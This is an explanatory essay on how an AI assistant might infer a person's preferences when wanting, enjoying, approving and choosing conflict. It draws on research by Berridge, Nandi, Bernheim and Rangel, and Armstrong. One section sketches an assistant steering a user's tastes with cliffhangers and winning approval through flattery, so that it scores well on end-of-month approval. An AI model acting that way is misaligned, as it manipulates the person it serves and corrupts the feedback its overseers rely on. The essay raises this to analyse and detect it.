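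*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) describes a similar gap in 20 young adults, who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They blamed the gap on the algorithm. The feeds they designed for an imaginary person were more reliable than a feed built for engagement, and the participants considered them more satisfying. The study excluded volunteers who showed no gap, so it can't show how common the gap is. A feed designed for someone else may also reflect what people think others should read more than what they want to read themselves.

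### When a system changes the feedback

Methods for combining sources usually treat a person's preferences as fixed while a machine learns about them. But an assistant that chooses what Ana sees every night could change both what she does and what she approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adapts the standard model of decisions to allow for this. Instead of a single reward function, it uses a family of them:

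R_θ(s, a, s′)

where θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences at the time. The machine can influence θ, and the same event can have a different reward after θ changes.

Suppose Ana's assistant has two plans for the next month. It can help her get to bed at eleven, or it can recommend series with such good cliffhangers that she comes to think late nights are worth it:

| Plan | Value by her present preferences | Value by her preferences after the plan |
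|---|---|---|
| Help her get to bed | 2 | 2 |
| Win her over to late nights | −1 | 3 |

An assistant that aims for the highest approval at the end of the month will choose the cliffhangers, although Ana would object to that plan now. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence when preferences can change.

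This also makes conflict between sources a less reliable way to detect bias. After a month of cliffhangers, Ana watches late into the night and approves of it. Her actions and approvals no longer conflict, so an observer who looked only at the new data would find no sign of bias.

An assistant might also change Ana's feedback without changing what she wants. If it praises her spontaneity whenever she stays up, she may give it a thumbs-up and still want to be rested. Her approval would then reflect her preferences less accurately than before, whereas in the cliffhanger case it may accurately reflect a new preference.

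The observer could look for both effects by turning the recommendations off in randomly chosen weeks, or by comparing Ana's approvals with those she gave before she had the assistant. Both comparisons are imperfect because the effects of earlier recommendations may last. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues had a similar limitation. Its baseline was tweets from accounts that people followed, but people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so over time the algorithm influences the baseline too.

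Even a perfect experiment would show only that the assistant changed Ana's preferences. A friend who introduces her to jazz changes them too, and few people would want an observer to rely on her old taste instead of her new one. Distinguishing the friend's influence from the month of cliffhangers requires a normative assumption about which influences on a person are acceptable.

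## Which source should count when wanting, enjoying and approving differ?

Nearly all of these methods assume that a single reward function explains everything a person does and says. But Ana may want one thing at eleven in the evening, enjoy another and approve of a third at breakfast, and an observer could record all three correctly. There would then be no single ranking to infer, and someone would have to decide which of the three an assistant should act on.

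### Wanting without liking

In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that the brain handles "wanting", the pull towards a reward, separately from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Liking depends on a network of small, fragile "hotspots", whereas wanting depends on a large, robust system that uses dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. Berridge suggests this may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

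Experimenters can change wanting without much changing liking. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of this research, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food, work harder for it and eat more. Lowering or blocking dopamine has the opposite effect. Neither change reliably alters how much animals or people seem to like the reward when they get it.

Wanting and liking usually rise and fall together. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* gives addiction as the most prominent exception, since people may crave a drug long after it stops giving them pleasure, even when they know it is harming them. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* (2026) describes a milder case, in which the sight or smell of rich food makes people eat more without a matching increase in enjoyment.

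Berridge's sense of "wanting" is narrower than the ordinary one. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes an urge triggered by a cue from a desire for a goal the person could state. Ana's wish to be rested on Thursday is a desire for such a goal, while the few seconds before the next episode starts may trigger an urge.

In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls disputes the separation between wanting and enjoying, which he calls "apparent". In his theory, the same specification of a reward explains both the effort to get it and the emotion when it arrives. He treats the pull of a cue as a conditioned response that can influence deliberate action.

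An observer could therefore treat Ana's urge to watch the next episode as a bias in her action selector, as before, or model wanting with its own reward function. Brain research might show that a separate mechanism produces the urge, but someone would still have to decide whether the urge should count at all.

### One measurement for each type

Nandi (2018), in *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, proposed giving each type its own reward function and then combining them. The proposal came out of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out research on AI safety. It adds approving to Berridge's two types and defines all three:

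| Type | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The pleasure a person experiences | Facial expressions, body language or questionnaires |
| Wanting | What triggers a person to act | Actions, through inverse reinforcement learning |
| Approving | What a person thinks they should do, given their goals and self-image | Ratings of how much they approve of each situation |

Nandi gives examples of how liking, wanting and approving can differ. People may like and want chocolate but disapprove of eating it, or like and approve of a hobby but rarely feel motivated to start. To compare them in one person, an observer would list a set of situations, such as the possible states of a living room, collect all three kinds of evidence about each one, and rescale the results.

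Wanting, enjoying and approving are harder to measure separately than to define. Nandi writes that wanting always precedes action, but also lists working as something people approve of without wanting or liking it. Since people do go to work, inverse reinforcement learning would infer that they want to. Actions seem to reflect approval and long-term goals as well as urges. Facial expressions can also mislead, because someone who cries throughout a film may be enjoying it.

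### Bob's diet

Nandi's worked example is about Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth. There are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob sees sugar and eats it | 5 | 20 | −10 |
| Bob sees sugar and resists | 0 | −20 | 5 |
| Bob neither sees sugar nor eats it | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Nandi compares several rules for turning these numbers into one reward function. The simplest uses wanting alone, which describes how Bob will act, or approving alone, which describes how he thinks he should act. A "distance" rule penalises each type for falling short of 100:

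R = −(100 − liking)² − (100 − wanting)² − (100 − approving)²

One rule squares the shortfalls, so a very low score for wanting, enjoying or approving counts for more than several slightly low ones. Under a "threshold" rule, the result is the lowest of the three scores if that score is below −5. Otherwise, the result is the approving score if that is below 0, and the average of all three scores if it is not.

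| Rule | Eats sugar | Resists | Doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting alone | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Approving alone | −10 | 5 | 5 |
| Distance | −27,525 | −33,425 | −29,025 |
| Threshold | −10 | −20 | 1.7 |

An assistant that used wanting alone or the distance rule would bring Bob the biscuits, while one that used the threshold rule would put them in a cupboard. Bob is the same in both cases, and more data about him would not show which rule to use.

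The result also depends on the units, as it did when averaging ratings with inferred rewards. If the observer had recorded wanting on a scale half as large, the distance rule would score eating at −29,225 and not seeing the sugar at −29,025, so the biscuits would go in the cupboard after all.

Nandi tests the rules against three requirements. If one outcome beats another on all three types, its combined score should be higher. Approval, or some set of fixed principles, should be able to veto an outcome. And no type should do much worse than the others. Nandi reports that the threshold rule meets all three requirements, but it can fail the first. Suppose one outcome scores −4 for liking, −4 for wanting and −1 for approving, and another scores −3, −3 and 1. The second is better on every type, but the rule ranks the first higher because it gives the first its approval score of −1 and the second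 its average of about −1.7.

Only one comparison in Bob's case needs no trade-off between the types. Not seeing the biscuits is at least as good as resisting them on enjoying and approving, and better on wanting. So if Bob isn't going to eat them, he is better off with them out of sight, however much weight each type deserves. (The three outcomes don't cover whether he would mind an assistant hiding them.) Similarly, if Ana is going to bed at eleven anyway, it may be better for her if the next episode doesn't start.

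Nandi suggests several ways to choose a rule, including asking people how they would like to combine their own preferences, trying a rule where mistakes do little harm, and giving more weight to the type of preference the observer can measure most accurately. Accuracy seems the wrong basis for this choice, because an assistant could measure the strength of a craving perfectly and still not know whether to satisfy it.

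### Choosing what makes you less happy

A large survey shows that some real people expect to choose against their own happiness. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) questioned 1,066 patients in a Denver waiting room, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 students at Cornell University. Each question described two options, such as a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and one that paid $140,000 and allowed 6. Some people said which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. Others answered only one of these questions, so that the first answer couldn't influence the second.

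Among people who answered both, the answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. The disagreements mostly went in one direction:

| A or B | Happier with A, would choose B | Happier with B, would choose A |
|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income (patients) | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income (telephone) | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income (students) | 23% | 1% |
| Following a passion or a practical career (students) | 35% | 3% |
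| Socialising or sleep (students) | 6% | 17% |
| An apple or an orange (students) | 3% | 2% |

(The figures for students leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way.)

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap, because careless answers would tend to go in both directions, as they did with the fruit. Mistakes about what will make people happy can't explain it either, because people rely on the same expectations for both answers. A student who wrongly thinks that sleep would make her happier still thinks so when she says she would go out.

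Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect other parts of their lives. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status also helped to explain it. People may willingly give up some happiness for these things, or they may give them too much weight and choose wrongly. The survey results are consistent with both explanations. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, a later account of this research, raises the possibility that scientists have misread what people want. The survey's choices were also hypothetical, and some students may have picked the practical career because it sounded sensible.

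### Letting choice decide

Economists usually defer to a person's choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) worked out how to do this when those choices conflict with each other. They think an adviser should be guided by a person's choices because that person made them, whatever the cause, and not because they are evidence of hidden preferences.

They describe each situation by the set of options X and a condition d, such as the time of day, the default option or a random number that the person has just heard. C(X, d) stands for whatever the person would be willing to choose there. They then define a relation P*:

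x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in G that offers both x and y

Here G is the set of situations the observer decides to count. In words, x is better than y if the person never chooses y in G when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that under weak assumptions P* never forms a cycle, and that no other criterion can make finer distinctions without overruling some choice in G.

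P* doesn't rank two options when a person's choices between them conflict. Suppose watching a 45-minute episode would leave Ana with an hour less rest. On the sofa at eleven at night she chooses to watch, but when she sets the television's timer at noon she chooses bed. P* then ranks neither option above the other. Adding situations to G, the set of choice situations an observer counts, can remove comparisons but can't create new ones, so the more conflicting choices the observer counts, the fewer options P* can rank.

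Treating "watching, chosen at eleven" and "watching, chosen at noon" as different options might avoid the conflict, but Ana's choices would then give an assistant no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel object that the option would also change when someone else makes the decision. An assistant would be offering "watching, chosen by the assistant", which Ana has never had a chance to accept or refuse.

The observer has to remove some situations from G to get a firmer answer. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when a person has misunderstood the options because of inattention, poor memory or a wrong forecast. A choice is a mistake if the person made it in such a situation and it conflicts with their choices elsewhere. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only to the left before stepping into the road. An observer would not conclude that the visitor wanted to be hit by a car, because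 the visitor avoids traffic when paying attention to it.

If Ana wrongly thinks at eleven that the episode lasts twenty minutes, the observer could discount her choice to watch and go by the timer. But if she knows exactly how long it is and how tired she will be, she hasn't misunderstood anything, and her choice has to count. A critic could say that this ignores temptation, which is Ana's whole problem. In their work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel offer a partial reply. They cite evidence that repeated drug use makes part of the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction around cues linked to the drug, so they exclude choices made near those cues. Perhaps an episode that starts by itself has a similar effect on Ana, but someone would have to show this, and also justify calling the brain's response a bad forecast instead of a strong desire.

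People also choose under pressure. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) describes Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. It would be odd to say that she prefers soul-crushing work. P* doesn't imply that she does, since it compares the job only with the alternatives she had. But a system that counts how many people take such jobs, and offers more of them, would wrongly treat them as preferring that work. Edelman would count a choice as an expression of someone's values only if those values guided the search for options. Janet believes in taking responsibility for her family. If that belief had guided her search, she would have considered many ways to do that, not just any job that paid.

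A more general objection is that people often don't know what will be good for them. *Ecological Engineering* argues that people underestimate how quickly they get used to new circumstances, so they overestimate how much happier a higher income will make them. Bernheim and Rangel could exclude choices based on wrong forecasts as mistakes, but if wrong forecasts affect most important decisions, there may be few choices left in G. For people with severe dementia, they suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgment is sound, which in Ana's case would mean learning her preferences from someone else.

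People who treat choice as the authority therefore make their normative assumptions when they decide what belongs in G and when they separate the options from the conditions. Someone who thinks distance improves judgment would exclude the choices Ana makes on the sofa, while someone who thinks people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them would exclude the timer. Bernheim and Rangel describe both views and accept that choices alone can't settle which is right.

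### Letting reflection decide

Ana may want another episode and also wish she didn't. Philosophers call the wish a second-order desire, because it is about her other desires. If she identifies with the wish, it seems natural to let it decide. In their surveys, Benjamin and colleagues asked people which option they thought they would choose, and then "which would you want yourself to choose?" The second question comes close to measuring second-order desires.

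Armstrong gave such wishes a large role in a research agenda he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He held that both actions and statements can misrepresent what people prefer, and that their actual preferences at a given moment are the judgments they make in their own heads. Most of these judgments are partial. For example, a person might imagine going to the cinema with and without a friend, and prefer going with the friend, without considering anything else in the world.

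Armstrong proposes collecting and combining these partial preferences. By default, the method adds together preferences about the world. Preferences about the kind of person one wants to be are more fragile, so it combines them so as not to lose too much of any one. Strong meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's preferences or how to combine them, can override these defaults. If Ana firmly wants her wish for sleep to outrank her wish for another episode, the combination should change to reflect that.

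Approval can be a poor guide when it comes from other people's expectations. Ana's aunt, for example, may rest every Sunday and enjoy it, but think she shouldn't because she grew up in a family that considered it shameful. An assistant that followed her approval would schedule chores for her Sundays instead of rest. Approval can also be misinformed. Bob may disapprove of sugar only because he read an article that was wrong.

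The reply is to improve the conditions for reflection. Someone could show Bob better evidence and see whether he still disapproves. Ana's aunt could spend a month resting without guilt, or someone could ask her whether she wants her family's view of Sundays to guide her. This is much like excluding choices based on misunderstanding, and it requires a similar decision about which approvals count. Edelman suggests the more concrete question of whether the person wishes the situation had been different. Ana may find it easier to say whether she wants episodes to start by themselves than to pass judgment on her character.

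Asking about meta-preferences doesn't always settle a conflict, though. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice between choices is just another choice. Suppose Ana decides at noon whether her noon self or her eleven o'clock self should control the television. She makes this decision well before the next episode, so it can't show whether deciding in advance makes her judgment better or worse. A further choice about which self should make that decision raises the same problem, and so on without end. Choices at different levels may also contradict each other.

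Armstrong avoids an endless series by building in defaults and safeguards to ensure the process reaches an answer. He also rejects refining a person's preferences until all the levels agree, a state known as reflective equilibrium. Very simple preferences agree with each other easily, so pushing for agreement could throw away much of what a person cares about. Many different people might end up with similar preferences, which he takes as a sign that the process has discarded too much information about them.

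These seem good reasons to stop early, but the result then depends on where the designer stops. The normative assumptions are in the defaults and in the decision to put what people think is better ahead of what they do or enjoy. Ana's meta-preferences can change the defaults, but only through a procedure that someone else wrote.

### Letting experience decide

A drug user may crave a drug that no longer gives any pleasure, and Ana's aunt disapproves of a rest that does her good. In such cases, perhaps the observer should ask how each outcome feels. This would explain what is wrong with both the craving and the guilt. It would also allow for people who can't predict their own happiness, because the observer would measure their experience after the event. Nandi suggests that satisfaction in hindsight might be a more complete type of preference, which an observer could use to decide how much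 the other types should count.

The survey results are a problem for this view. Many students said they would take the practical career even though they expected to be less happy, and some of them may have cared more about purpose or their families. An assistant that steered them towards the happier option would be overruling a choice they had thought about. A defender could answer that the surveys used too narrow an idea of happiness. The Denver surveys give this some support, because a question about satisfaction with life as a whole matched people's choices more closely than questions about happiness did. It still differed from choice in 11 per cent of cases. A measure broad enough to include purpose, family and everything else people care about might always match their choices, but it would no longer measure experience.

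The observer also has to decide which experience to measure. Ana may enjoy an episode, feel dreadful at seven the next morning, and remember the whole week fondly on Sunday. Adding up her feelings minute by minute could favour going to bed, while her later memory favours watching. A further problem is that an assistant could raise her satisfaction in hindsight by changing what she cares about, as in the month of cliffhangers. Bernheim grants that measuring well-being directly is an appealing idea, but writes that it runs into serious conceptual difficulties.

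The main normative assumption behind treating experience as the deciding source is that only experience matters to how well a person's life goes. There are also smaller assumptions about which feelings to record and how to add them up over time.

### Doing without a single ranking

There may be no fact about which evening Ana prefers overall. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and that those values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a common scale. When an observer asks Ana to weigh rest against an evening with her sister, she may be working out an answer rather than reporting one she already had.

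Incommensurable options differ from equally good ones. Suppose Ana can't decide between a job near her sister and a more interesting job in another city. If the two were equal, an extra £50 a year for one should settle it, so if she still can't decide, they aren't equal. A single reward function can't represent this, because it gives each job a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

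*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists alternatives that leave some options unranked. One gives each outcome several numbers, such as one for rest and one for enjoyment. Another gives each outcome a range. For Ana, an hour of rest might be worth anywhere from 36 to 54 minutes of viewing, the values her two switch points would imply if each were unbiased. If an episode would replace an hour of rest, an assistant can start a 60-minute one, and dim the lights instead of starting a 30-minute one, because each choice is better at every value in the range. A 45-minute episode falls within the range, so it and the hour of rest remain unranked.

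This gives almost the same result as Bernheim and Rangel's approach. They prove that if a person has a consistent ranking under each condition, and every set of options can occur under every condition, then x P* y exactly when all the rankings put x above y. The same evenings therefore remain undecided whether we say that Ana's choices conflict or that her values have no fixed exchange rate.

An obvious objection is that the assistant can't avoid making a decision. At eleven o'clock the next episode either starts or it doesn't, even if the assistant leaves the settings alone. If it always kept the default, the company that designed the television would decide whether the next episode starts, and so influence when Ana goes to bed.

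One reply is that an assistant can act well without a complete ranking. It could avoid options that are worse in every respect, as with Bob and the biscuits, and ask Ana about the rest. If asking prompts her to form a preference, she has at least formed it herself. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant instead of trying to maximise one person's preferences. The paper would reserve reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. For example, someone booking flights may be happy to value an hour saved at £20.

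That ideal also contains normative assumptions. A good assistant might remind Ana once that it is eleven and then do as she asks, as a considerate friend would. Or it might hold her to the bedtime she chose at noon, as a personal trainer might hold a client to a training plan. People can discuss which they want from an assistant without first agreeing on what Ana really prefers, but they would still be deciding how far her choice at noon should bind her at night.
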